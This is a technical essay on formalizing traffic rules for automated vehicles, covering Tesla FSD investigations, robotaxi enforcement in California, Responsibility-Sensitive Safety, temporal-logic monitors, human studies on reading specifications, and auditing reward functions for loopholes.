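In October 2025, NHTSA opened a broader investigation into about 2.9 million vehicles. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires, 23 injuries and no deaths. The most common reports involved cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. In some of the red-light crashes, the car apparently stopped, then drove on while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

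Few of these violations look like habits copied from human drivers, since people rarely drive into oncoming traffic habitually. They are more likely to be errors in detecting a light or a lane, or in choosing a path. A formula can't prevent the detection errors, because a monitor detects no violation when the camera data wrongly shows a green light.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for data that would distinguish these causes. For each crash, Tesla had to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including the signal state the software detected and the manoeuvre it planned. The agency also asked for the distance driven with FSD engaged, which is needed to calculate a violation rate. By then it had received 62 complaints, up from 44 in October.

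The request defines the alleged defect to include any response to signals, signs or lane markings that may be a traffic violation, whereas in 2022 the defect was one named function. Ott (2026) reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that Tesla has argued it repeatedly tells drivers to be ready to intervene. NHTSA is examining whether drivers get enough warning to intervene. Tesla had until February 23, 2026, to answer the request, and the investigation was apparently still open that autumn.

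Tesla's robotaxis have no driver to intervene. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition about roughly 1,000 of them, supported by three videos. The agency counts four incidents and no crashes. It has not yet opened an investigation. According to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026), it has until about January 21, 2027, to decide whether to open one.

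Speeding can also come from a chosen tolerance. The Swedish outlet Dagens PS reports in *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* that Tesla, while seeking approval in the EU, has promised that its cars won't exceed speed limits by more than 10%. The formula for this is the ordinary speed rule with the limit multiplied by 1.1. Applied to the German truck rule, the same tolerance would raise the cap from 80 to 88 km/h, so a truck at 85 km/h would comply despite exceeding the legal limit.

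### Citing a car without a driver

If a supervised Tesla runs a red light, the police can fine the driver. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn. There was no driver to cite, so the police department notified the company.

California changed this on July 1, 2026, through a law called AB 1777. Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance to the company (Asperin, 2026, *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*; El Comercio). The notice lists the violation, time, place and number plate. The company must report the incident to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or 24 hours in serious cases. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the company's permit for repeated or serious violations.

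Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Speedway Media that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large technology company. He sees more value in the record of notices, which lets the department act on patterns. Patterns are especially useful with software, because fifty notices for the same manoeuvre by one fleet probably result from one threshold or one faulty predicate rather than from fifty different drivers.

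Violation notices record only what an officer sees. A fleet that rolls through empty junctions at night might never receive one, even though its own logs contain every case. A regulator that wanted a violation rate would have to run monitors on those logs and decide which thresholds to use.

*What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how other states are still working out how to penalise the companies. California has already added another law, SB 1246, which takes effect in July 2028. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the law penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. A designer could easily mistake this threshold for a permitted delay and build a planner that lets a car block a fire engine for up to 30 minutes.

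Some enforcement also targets cars that are too cautious. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions with dead traffic lights and waited for remote staff to confirm that they could go, which held up traffic across the city. California law requires drivers to treat a dead signal as a stop sign, so the cars could legally have continued.

### Should automated cars drive as people do?

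Manas and Paschke distinguish explicit norms, which are written down, from implicit ones, which drivers learn from experience and local tradition. They want formalized rules to cover both, but this is difficult when the two conflict.

Musk essentially argues that the rolling stop served the purpose of the rule. A human driver may need to stop to look both ways, but cameras can watch every direction while the car moves. At 2.5 m/s, a car that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in about 1.1 m. If the junction is empty, the manoeuvre seems to endanger no one.

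But the function can use only what the car has detected. If the car misses a cyclist, the same error removes the stop that would have given it more time to detect them. Skipping the stop also saves little time. Braking to a halt and pulling away again at 2 m/s² takes about 1.3 s longer than rolling through at 2.5 m/s. Most of the delay at a formalized stop sign comes from the three-second wait, so shortening that wait would remove most of the annoyance and still leave a real stop.

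Predictability is a better argument for following custom in general, but it hardly helps Tesla's case, because the function worked only when no relevant moving cars were nearby. The argument is stronger for speed on a busy road, where a car that keeps to the limit may be overtaken constantly, but someone still has to decide whose driving counts as the custom. Automated cars that match the traffic also become part of what engineers measure next time, so a tolerance fitted to common practice can drift upwards.

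Defenders of custom can also point out that police overlook many minor breaches, but an officer can overlook a rolling stop on an empty street and still fine the same driver for one outside a school. A software threshold applies the same leniency everywhere, and Tesla made that decision for more than 50,000 cars.

The case against copying unlawful habits seems stronger, at least for stop signs. If a rule is stricter than it needs to be, a legislature can change it. Idaho, for example, has let cyclists treat stop signs as give-way signs since 1982. A similar law for automated cars could set conditions on speed, visibility and other road users, and engineers could write those conditions into the formula as a legal exception.

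## Finding the hazards that full compliance leaves

A car that follows every formalized rule can still crash. Sometimes the formalized rules omit a provision of the traffic code that would have prevented the collision, and engineers can add a formula for it. In other cases the car obeyed every specific provision of the code, so engineers have no missing provision to formalize.

### What the rule sets leave out

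Manas and colleagues say that encoding an entire traffic code is so difficult that researchers often start with a subset. In their intersection study, Maierhofer and colleagues list what their subset excludes. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations.

| Excluded from the study | Situation that its rules miss |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians, cyclists and crossings | Turning right across the path of a cyclist who is going straight on |
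| Blocked views | Pulling out past a hedge |
| Signals from police officers | Driving on at a green light when an officer orders traffic to stop |
| Rail vehicles and buses | Turning left in front of a tram |
| Congestion and waiting inside the junction | Entering on green and blocking the cross traffic |
| Behaviour before the junction | Braking very late for a stop line |

Since no predicate refers to cyclists, a car can knock one down while turning and still satisfy all five rules. Newer collections cover more road users. ScenicRules, the benchmark by Chang and colleagues, has separate rules for pedestrians and cyclists. One requires the car to slow down if it is approaching a pedestrian or cyclist quickly and is predicted to come too close.

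Accident statistics give some idea of how much the gaps matter. Maierhofer and colleagues cite these causes of car accidents in Germany in 2019:

| Cause | Share | Munich rules that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning, U-turns, reversing, joining traffic, pulling away from the roadside | 18.9% | Turning in front of other vehicles. The ban on U-turns and reversing covers motorways only |
| Priority mistakes | 17.6% | Stop signs, traffic lights and right of way, between vehicles only |
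| Too little distance | 16.1% | Safe distance, in the motorway set |
| Inappropriate speed | 10.8% | Speed limits, in the motorway set |

The four groups add up to 63.4%, so more than a third of the accidents had other causes. The rules also cover each group only partly. The paper doesn't break down the 18.9%, so it is unclear how much comes from turning and how much from manoeuvres that no intersection rule covers.

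Maierhofer and colleagues consider accidents caused by following too closely or driving too fast rather simple to prevent, because a car only has to keep its distance or slow down. Obeying a posted limit is that simple, but on an icy street the car also has to estimate the grip of its tyres to find a suitable speed.

### Three collisions without a broken rule

In the following cases the ego vehicle drives at 50 km/h, reacts in 0.3 s and can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 16 m to stop.

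In the first case, the ego vehicle goes straight at a green light while a driver on the cross street runs the red. The traffic-light rule restricts only cars that face yellow or red, and the other intersection rules don't protect a driver who has no right of way. Neither Munich rule set contains a general ban on collisions, so the ego vehicle could detect the other car, drive into it without braking and still satisfy every formula.

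Yet the ego vehicle may be able to avoid the crash. If both cars drive at 50 km/h and would meet 5 m beyond the other car's stop line, the other car can no longer stop at the line once it is 12 m away. Each car is then 17 m from the meeting point. The ego vehicle can just stop in time if it brakes at once, while a human driver who takes a second to react would reach the meeting point at 43 km/h.

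A driver who ran a red light hit a Waymo van in Arizona in 2018. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) cite the crash in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* as evidence that automated cars can't avoid every accident in mixed traffic.

In the second case, the ego vehicle stops at a stop sign and the car behind runs into it. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s², a driver 10 m behind who takes a second to react covers 14 m before braking and hits it, even with equally good brakes. If it starts earlier and brakes at 2 m/s², the same driver has plenty of room to stop. The StVO restricts hard braking on all roads, but the formula for that rule is in the motorway set, so both stops satisfy the intersection rules. If the driver behind is looking at a phone, even the gentle stop may end in a collision.

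In the third case, a child runs out from behind a parked van 12 m ahead. The ego vehicle is driving at the speed limit and hits the child at about 30 km/h. If it had been driving at 40 km/h, it would have stopped a metre short of the child.

### The general duty of care

Traffic law deals with such situations mainly through a general duty of care. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes it as a duty to exercise "reasonable care" in acts that could harm others. What counts as reasonable depends on social norms and court rulings, which change over time. The broad duties in section 1 of the StVO play a similar role.

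Engineers can write part of this duty as a predicate when they know who might be harmed and where. The Munich definition of "not endangering", for example, requires a time gap between the two vehicles of at least 1.0 s if the ego vehicle crosses first and 0.5 s if the other vehicle does.

The car's data doesn't include the position of the child behind the van, so a predicate has to refer to people who may not exist. It could require the car to be able to stop for a child who runs out from behind any parked vehicle. A child who runs at 3 m/s and starts 1.5 m from the car's path reaches it in half a second. The car must either pass within that time or be able to stop in the distance it would otherwise cover in that time. With the brakes described above, this limits the car to 3.2 m/s, or about 12 km/h, beside every row of parked cars.

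Almost nobody drives like that, and the duty of care only requires care about dangers that a driver has reason to expect, such as children near a school. The predicate would therefore need a threshold for how likely it is that a child is hidden from view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that nobody could drive if they had to prepare for the worst from every other driver.

Manas and colleagues describe a method that uses the rest of a scene to infer which kinds of object the sensors have missed. Its first guess is right 87% of the time on real driving data. The method could warn a car that pedestrians are likely to be present, but it could not predict when one will step into the road.

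A ban on all collisions is much easier to formalize, but it is unfair to a car that is not to blame. In ScenicRules, the rule against collisions with vehicles applies regardless of blame, so a car at a stop sign breaks the rule if another driver hits it from behind.

### Searching for violations in simulation

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022), in *LawBreaker*, tested Baidu's Apollo driving software against Chinese traffic law. They wrote the laws in a language based on STL, and a search program looked for simulated situations in which Apollo would break them. The program started with 20 random tests, picked those that came closest to a new kind of violation, and varied details such as positions, speeds and weather to create the next 20.

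Apollo broke 14 of the 24 laws tested. Accidents occurred in 173 of the tests, 77 with Apollo 5.0 and 96 with Apollo 6.0, which uses deep learning and drove more aggressively. In some tests it rushed through a yellow light, and in others it misjudged the distance to a turning bus while overtaking. Across three scenarios and both versions, the guided search found an average of 23 of the 82 possible kinds of violation, only modestly more than the 20 found by random testing.

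These results come from old software. They can't show how often lawful driving ends in a crash, because Sun and colleagues counted an accident only if Apollo also broke a law in the same test. Apollo was also given the true positions of other road users, which excludes crashes caused by failing to detect someone.

Some formulas require more than the law does. Article 38 of the Chinese regulations allows cars to drive on at a green light, but the formula requires them to start moving within two time steps if no one with priority is in the way. A car that waits longer therefore violates the formula without violating the article.

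Another formula could make a compliant car more dangerous. If the light is yellow and the stop line is up to 3.5 m ahead, the car must nearly stop within three time steps, whatever its speed. From 50 km/h, even full braking takes 12 m, so the car would stop inside the junction. The Munich rule avoids this by requiring a stop only if the car can brake in time.

A rule set can include pedestrians and still fail to protect them. In LawBreaker, a pedestrian on a crossing counts as "ahead" only within five metres of the car, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than 0.4 s.

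### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a formal model of who causes a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. They start from the observation that a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't guarantee that none of them will hit it. Their goal is therefore a car that never causes an accident, even if it is sometimes involved in one. The model formalizes five common-sense rules:

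1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on the right of way if another driver hasn't given it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

RSS defines a safe gap for following another car and a "proper response" for when the gap becomes too small. After its reaction time, the rear car must brake at a set minimum rate until the gap is safe again. If it does this and the car ahead brakes no harder than the assumed maximum, the two can't collide. The parameters quoted in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) give a safe gap of 70 m at 108 km/h, compared with 11 m in the Munich motorway study, mainly because RSS lets the rear car brake gently.

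RSS adds to a list of traffic rules by specifying what each car must do once a situation has become dangerous, so an investigator can identify which car failed to do it. It also covers sideways gaps between cars. Its fifth rule requires a car to compensate for other people's mistakes, so the ego vehicle in the red-light case would have to brake if braking would prevent the crash.

Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it doesn't come from national law. RSS can also conflict with that law. If a car is waiting at a red light and the driver behind isn't braking, RSS may require the waiting car to roll forward across the line. Its definition of a permitted evasive manoeuvre restricts how the car moves relative to other road users, but doesn't require the car to obey the light.

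RSS still allows collisions in which the ego vehicle is blameless. Hasuo's parameters assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 9 m/s² from 108 km/h, its stopping distance is 6 m shorter than assumed. A follower that kept exactly the required gap and then did only the minimum the model requires would hit it at about 25 km/h. Under the distance rule, the follower is not to blame, although most cars can brake twice as hard as the required 4 m/s². The fifth rule reduces this hazard by requiring an evasive manoeuvre, such as harder braking, if one is available.

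Requiring drivers to allow for harder braking by the car ahead would prevent more of these collisions, but it would also lengthen every gap. With no limit on the assumed braking, drivers would have to treat each car ahead as if it were stationary, which would make normal traffic impossible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set values such as this limit.

The evasive rule has shortcomings too. It predicts the other car's path from its current acceleration, which may change a moment later. It also rules out manoeuvres that begin by breaking the RSS limits towards a third car, so it forbids a swerve that risks a scrape even if the swerve would prevent a severe crash.

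*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a machine-checked proof of the rules for cars driving one behind the other and describes how to turn the proven model into program code without losing the guarantee. A news release from the Japanese research institute NII and the funding agency JST presents an extension called Goal-Aware RSS that covers more driving situations. Hasuo cautions that the claim that a car has acted responsibly isn't strictly a theorem, because the five principles are informal.

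### RSS as temporal logic

Hekmatnejad and colleagues translated the rules on following distance and sideways gaps into STL. They left out right of way and limited visibility, for which their own example is a child behind a parked car. With X for "next", the formula for following has this structure:

G( (safe_gap ∧ X ¬safe_gap) ⇒ X proper_response )

The rule applies when a safe gap becomes unsafe. In 29 recorded motorway scenarios, 5.9% of the monitored trajectories violated the combined rules. But cars that were already too close in the first snapshot satisfied the rules vacuously, because their gap had not gone from safe to unsafe. After Hekmatnejad and colleagues added a rule for those cars, the share of trajectories with violations rose to 12.3%.

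The formula joins the duties of both cars with "and", so a violation alone doesn't show which car was at fault. The monitor also has to report which part of the formula failed. Of 220 violations of the car-following rule, 190 occurred because the rear car braked too little and nine because the front car braked too hard.

RSS and the German formula, R_G1, can give different results for the same cut-in. In one example, a car moves into the lane ahead of another and the gap becomes unsafe. Less than two seconds after the lane change, the rear car violates RSS because it isn't braking at 4 m/s², but it would still comply with R_G1 because of the three-second allowance for cut-ins.

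The verdicts also depend heavily on the parameters. In one busy scenario, the number of violations ranged from 20 to 902 as Hekmatnejad and colleagues varied the reaction time and acceleration limits. A regulator who set these values would largely determine how many drivers count as unsafe.

### Fault, involvement and avoidability

Crash records need the same distinctions. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles regardless of who was at fault, so a raw count includes crashes the automated vehicle was not to blame for. The agency's 2025 investigation of Tesla covers apparent traffic violations, so it leaves out crashes in which the car drove lawfully.

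A raw crash count can be misleading because it includes crashes that other drivers caused. If every crash involved two cars and each was equally likely to be at fault, a car that never caused a crash would still be in half as many crashes as an average car. A fleet with half the average crash rate could therefore cause no crashes, or it could cause some but be good at avoiding those that other drivers would cause.

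Whether a crash was avoidable is a separate question from fault:

| Collision | Specific rule broken | Fault under RSS | Avoidable by the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver runs a red light | No | Only if it could have evaded | Perhaps, with a very fast reaction |
| A driver hits it at a stop sign | No | Usually none | Sometimes, by braking earlier and more gently |
| A child runs out from behind a van | No | Depends on how much care limited visibility requires | Yes, at 40 km/h |

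*Search Based Test Case Generation* uses RSS to filter simulated tests, discarding those that don't satisfy the model's assumptions. In the remaining tests, the controlled car responds unsafely, which makes them useful for finding its faults. But such a filter could also discard the red-light case, in which a blameless car might still learn to avoid the crash.

Records of fatal crashes accumulate too slowly to reveal rare hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a system is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting the test again.

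### How much compliance prevents

Compliance still has value. Hasuo compares the RSS principles to contracts, which let each driver plan on the assumption that others will keep them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road followed the principles, no two of them would collide. A car that obeys the law is also easier to predict in most situations, though perhaps not for drivers who expect a rolling stop.

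In the German accident figures, priority mistakes, short following distances and inappropriate speed account for 44.5% of accidents, if the categories don't overlap. That is a rough upper limit on the share that would disappear if every driver followed the rules on them. A single compliant car would avoid a smaller share because it removes only its own mistakes. If other drivers make half of these mistakes, the car avoids at most about 22% of its accidents. That is still a substantial reduction, and a formula for turning or reversing could add to it.

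### A procedure for finding gaps

A team that wants to find the gaps in its rule set could proceed as follows:

1. Turn each stated assumption into a test. For "unobstructed view", park a van beside the road.
2. Compare the rules with the traffic code and with accident causes, and mark what they cover only partly. Include laws that the simulator can't test. Sun and colleagues couldn't test the rule that doors must be closed, because Apollo has no sensor for it.
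3. Add scenarios from outside the team. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) expresses dangerous situations from an international standard in STL and uses the RSS distance to define danger. Chang and colleagues used a language model to help reconstruct near-accidents from collision reports.
4. Search for drives that satisfy "all rules ∧ F(collision)". A search like LawBreaker's could do this by favouring tests in which the car keeps every rule and comes closest to a crash.
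5. Replay each crash with the ego vehicle driving more slowly or braking earlier. If the collision disappears, it was avoidable.
6. Decide on a remedy. A provision missing from the set needs a formula, and a lenient threshold needs a new value. If the crash was avoidable but no specific law applies, the team can add a requirement of its own.
7. Repeat the search, and check whether the new rule conflicts with the old ones.

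For the child behind the van, the search finds a collision at 50 km/h, and the replay shows that driving at 40 km/h prevents it. The team might then require 40 km/h beside parked vehicles near schools. A repeat search will find that if a child appears 8 m ahead, the car still hits the child at about 25 km/h. Someone then has to decide whether to lower the required speed again.

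## Testing whether the formalized reward is the right one

Before a car drives with a rule-based reward or constraint, someone such as a regulator or a manufacturer's safety manager has to approve it. This person needs more than a proof that every planned trajectory satisfies the formulas. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which deals with robots that follow written instructions, notes that such a proof is relative to the translated specification, the link between its terms and real objects, and the modelled actions. The proof is a form of verification, which checks a system against its specification. The approver also needs validation, which checks whether the specification describes the behaviour that people want.

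### Who can check what

A formalized reward contains several kinds of choice, and no single expert can check them all.

| Choice | Who can check it | Test that would expose an error |
|---|---|---|
| Rules selected | Traffic lawyers, accident researchers | Compare the set with the traffic code and accident causes, and search for crashes that break no rule |
| Reading of the law | Lawyers who did not help to write the rules | Let them judge a sample of drives without seeing the monitor's verdicts |
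| Formula | A logic specialist | Have the specialist translate the formula back into plain language, and let a lawyer compare the result with the law |
| Predicates | Software engineers, traffic police | Evaluate each one on simple scenes, such as a single car on an empty road |
| Thresholds | Lawyers for legal values, vehicle engineers for physical ones | Vary each number and record where a verdict or a preferred trajectory changes |
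| Units and scaling | Any engineer on the project | Recompute the rankings in km/h instead of m/s |
| Aggregation over time and rules | Engineers, with a panel of road users | Compare a brief severe violation with a long mild one |
| Priorities | The regulator, after public consultation | Compare pairs in which each trajectory breaks a different rule |
| Added progress and comfort terms | Safety engineers | Compare a crash with staying parked, for short and long trips |

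The people who wrote a formula shouldn't be its only reviewers, because they are likely to read it as they meant it. Legal experts who review it need a form they can work with. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes a pipeline that turns legal text into structured English and then into Boolean logic. The result is drawn as "Lawmaps", which show how the legal requirements follow from one another. Legal experts can then check whether the rules capture the law's intent and whether the added thresholds are defensible.

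Checking a whole rule set for contradictions is harder. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes validating a set of STL requirements efficiently as an important open problem. Its method covers formulas with bounded time intervals. The "once" in the stop-sign rule R-IN1 has no time limit, so an auditor would have to add one before using such a method.

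A formalized reward can also prefer the right trajectory because of the wrong rule. When Chang and colleagues redefined "front", "left" and "right", the preferred trajectory changed in only 23 pairs, but the rule that decided the comparison changed 251 times. An auditor who looked only at the preferred trajectories would miss most of these changes, so the test results should include the deciding rule for each pair.

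### Can people tell what a formula permits?

Researchers often assume that formulas are easy to inspect. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for example, recommends STL for interpretable models partly because its expressions are easy to convert into natural language.

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this assumption on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and an STL specification that limited the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, at least one such plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases, in which the specification appeared as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree.

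Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, and always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

The participants were usually right about valid specifications, but when a specification allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. This is the more dangerous error for an approver because it lets a faulty rule through. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

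People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Most participants preferred the English text, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people.

A year later, in a follow-up also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge specifications for a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to support each answer by drawing trajectories that the specification permitted. They had to draw three winning trajectories to call it valid, or one losing trajectory to call it invalid. For one of these two groups, a monitor checked that the trajectories satisfied the specification.

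Average accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The group with the monitor scored 67%, the group without it 66%, and the group that drew nothing 62%. These differences weren't significant, but the analysis covered only about 15 people per group, so it could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points.

Splitting a specification into levels may help more. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), 20 people with a technical background answered questions about a robot arm that sorts blocks. They got 65.0% right with ordinary formulas and 86.3% with formulas split into levels. The study excluded people with low scores, so both figures are probably too high for an ordinary reviewer.

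*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that learners and researchers make similar errors with LTL. According to Siu and colleagues, many of these errors occurred when people translated English into LTL, while people tended to do well in the other direction. This gives some support for checking a formula by having someone who hasn't seen the original sentence translate it back into plain language.

None of these experiments involved traffic law or lawyers. Siu and colleagues suggest that training in auditing might help more than training in writing specifications, and lawyers have practice looking for cases that a rule handles badly. But a traffic formula is harder to judge than these games because its meaning also depends on how its predicates are defined.

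A committee should therefore review drives that satisfy the rules instead of being asked to approve the formulas. Search software could produce these drives, and the committee could look for any that it would forbid. The approver can also test the reviewers by planting known errors among the formulas, such as the misprinted definition of unnecessary braking. If the reviewers miss most of these errors, their approval of the other formulas is weak evidence that those formulas are correct.

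### Sanity checks for the whole reward

Even if every formula is correct, the total reward can rank a worse drive above a better one. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks for reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and applied them to published driving rewards. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten closely.

One way to test a reward is to check whether it ranks two outcomes as almost anyone would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine rewards whose totals they could estimate, seven scored the crash higher.

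A reward based on rule robustness can fail in the same way. Suppose a car earns 0.1 points per metre driven and, ten times per second, loses one point for each metre its gap to the vehicle ahead is below the safe distance. After 5 km of a 10 km trip, it drives into a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s. With the parameters of the German motorway study, the safe distance is 26 m, so the car is too close for only the last 1.3 seconds and loses about 180 points. It has already earned 500, so the trip scores about 320 despite the crash, while a car that stays parked scores 0.

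Tripling the rule's weight gives the parked car the higher score on this trip, but not on a trip twice as long, because the other car then earns 1,000 points before it crashes.

Knox and colleagues also calculate how much risk a reward tolerates by finding the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If the distance rule in the example has a weight of 10, a successful trip earns 1,000 points and a crash loses a net 1,320. Driving then has a higher expected score than staying parked as long as the car crashes less than once every 18 km. All nine published rewards were also far too tolerant. Even the strictest accepted a crash rate about 2,000 times that of legally drunk 16- and 17-year-old American drivers.

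Raising the weight until the tolerated risk is reasonable makes the penalty for tailgating too large. Requiring at least 100,000 km between crashes would take a weight of about 55,000 on the distance rule. Being one metre too close in a single snapshot would then cancel the reward for 550 km of progress. No single weight on the distance rule can penalize both tailgating and crashing sensibly, so collisions need a separate term or rank.

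Another check is for reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that is supposed to lead to a good outcome instead of the outcome itself. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 publications did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. They accept obeying the law as a proper goal, so a penalty for breaking a rule needn't count as shaping. A reward for exceeding the safe distance by a wide margin probably does count, since the law doesn't require the widest gap. An auditor should ask the designer to define the true reward and the shaping separately, and to report the agent's total for each.

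Failing any of the remaining checks, apart from the one for loopholes, counts as a warning. They concern the following faults:

- **Missing outcomes.** A reward made only of traffic rules is indifferent to fuel use and passengers' fear.
- **Double counting.** If a reward contains both a safe-distance rule and a collision penalty, a rear-end crash costs points under both.
- **Trial and error.** All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards until the agent drove well. Doing the same with a legal threshold fits the law to one learning algorithm. The auditor should ask for a record of every change and the reason for it.
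- **Incomplete description.** Only one of the ten closely studied publications fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. For a robustness reward, the description must also include the units, the scaling constants and the score of a rule that doesn't apply.

### Two cars at a stop sign

The stop-sign rule R-IN1 requires a car to stand still (at no more than 0.1 m/s) for three seconds within 1.0 m of the line. The following audit tests the 1.0 m limit.

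The first car stops 1.5 m before the line, waits ten seconds, then pulls away at 1 m/s² and crosses. The second car approaches and crosses the line at a constant 0.4 m/s without stopping. Most people and most lawyers would say the first driver behaved better, even if the lawyers disagreed about whether 1.5 m is close enough.

The robustness score is the worst margin within the best three-second period before the crossing. The stopping car is 0.5 m too far from the line throughout its wait, so it scores −0.5. The creeping car covers 1.2 m in its last three seconds, so it is 0.2 m too far from the line when they begin, and it is 0.3 m/s too fast throughout. Its score is set by the larger shortfall, which gives −0.3. The car that never stops therefore gets a higher reward than the car that waits for ten seconds.

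The auditor now changes only the permitted distance from the line:

| Distance threshold | Car that stops | Car that creeps | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m (published value) | −0.5 | −0.3 | Creeping car |
| 1.3 m | −0.2 | −0.3 | Stopping car |
| 2.0 m | 0.1 | −0.3 | Stopping car |

The order switches at 1.2 m, only 20 cm from the published value. Measuring speed in km/h would reverse the order too.

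A yes-or-no monitor wouldn't reveal the fault, because at 1.0 m it gives both cars the same verdict, that they broke the rule. The wrong ranking appears only when the rule becomes a graded reward, so a rule that passed its tests as a monitor needs new tests before anyone trains an agent with it.

Raising the threshold to 2.0 m doesn't fully fix the problem, since a car that stops 2.5 m before the line then scores −0.5 and still ranks below the creeping car. This happens because the score counts half a metre of distance as worse than 0.3 m/s of speed. It would be better to rank the standstill above the distance. The auditor should then test many pairs with different stopping points and speeds, including pairs that the designer hasn't seen.

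### Exploiting the letter of a formula

Reinforcement learning is good at finding loopholes, or unintended ways to earn reward. Knox and colleagues describe a simple test for them. An auditor starts with a drive that includes undesirable behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the rewards for the two versions. If the original earns more, the reward function probably has a loophole.

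The stop-line monitor fails this test on fast roads, where a car can cross the line undetected between two snapshots. At ten snapshots per second, the monitor detects every crossing at 10 m/s but only 67% at 15 m/s. Suppose the penalty for running the sign is 7 points and stopping loses 6 points of progress. At 10 m/s, the agent does better by stopping. At 15 m/s, it does better by driving through, because the expected penalty is only 4.7 points and stopping loses at least 6. Speeding up before the sign also lowers the expected penalty. Once someone notices this loophole, an engineer can close it by checking the car's path between snapshots.

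This case is hypothetical, but trained agents have exploited rewards built from formal specifications. For example, the cart-pole agents of Gómez Ruiz and colleagues settled for the points from region A. They did so because of the number of points the designers had attached to each stage, not because of an error in the STL formulas that triggered the rewards.

Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving research they reviewed. They suspect that designers had already found the worst ones by trial and error and removed them through tuning. Some subtler ones remained. In one racing study, for example, the car kept to the centre of the track because the reward encouraged it, although a faster line was available. A loophole in a traffic formula could be just as hard to notice if it makes driving slightly less safe on a few roads.

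### Do formulas do better than weights?

A fair comparison would train two agents on the same roads with the same observations, one with hand-set weights and the other with formalized rules. The developers of each agent would get the same amount of time for tuning. Lawyers and road users would then judge the drives without knowing which agent produced them.

Existing experiments test narrower questions. Peiss and colleagues added three rule scores to a hand-tuned reward, so both of their agents had hand-set weights. Chang and colleagues' ranked rules agreed with human preferences about as often as logistic regression, which fits a weight to each feature. This suggests that ranked rules can describe human preferences as well as fitted weights do, but it doesn't show which would train the better driver.

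### Inspectable rules or hidden judgments

Supporters of formalization argue that it replaces hidden weights with statements that lawyers and the public can inspect and dispute. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a hand-set collision penalty is often hard to interpret because its meaning depends on the size of all the other rewards and penalties. A requirement to stand still for three seconds means the same thing whatever else the reward contains, so a lawyer can object to it without knowing the rest.

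They can also point to errors that readers can find in the published formulas, such as the clash between the motorway rules on safe distance and unnecessary braking. Gressenbuch and Althoff later replaced the braking rule. A badly chosen weight is much harder to identify as an error, because there is no legal text to compare it with. After an accident, a manufacturer with explicit rules can say which rule the car was following and why. Manas and colleagues consider this necessary for legal accountability.

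Critics reply that formalization relies on the same judgments and hides them by making them look like law. A reward labelled "StVO section 4(1)" sounds like the law, although its result depends on a reaction time that researchers chose. The experiments by Siu and colleagues strengthen this objection, since people tended to approve specifications whether or not they were valid. A legal label could make reviewers even less suspicious, though these studies did not test that.

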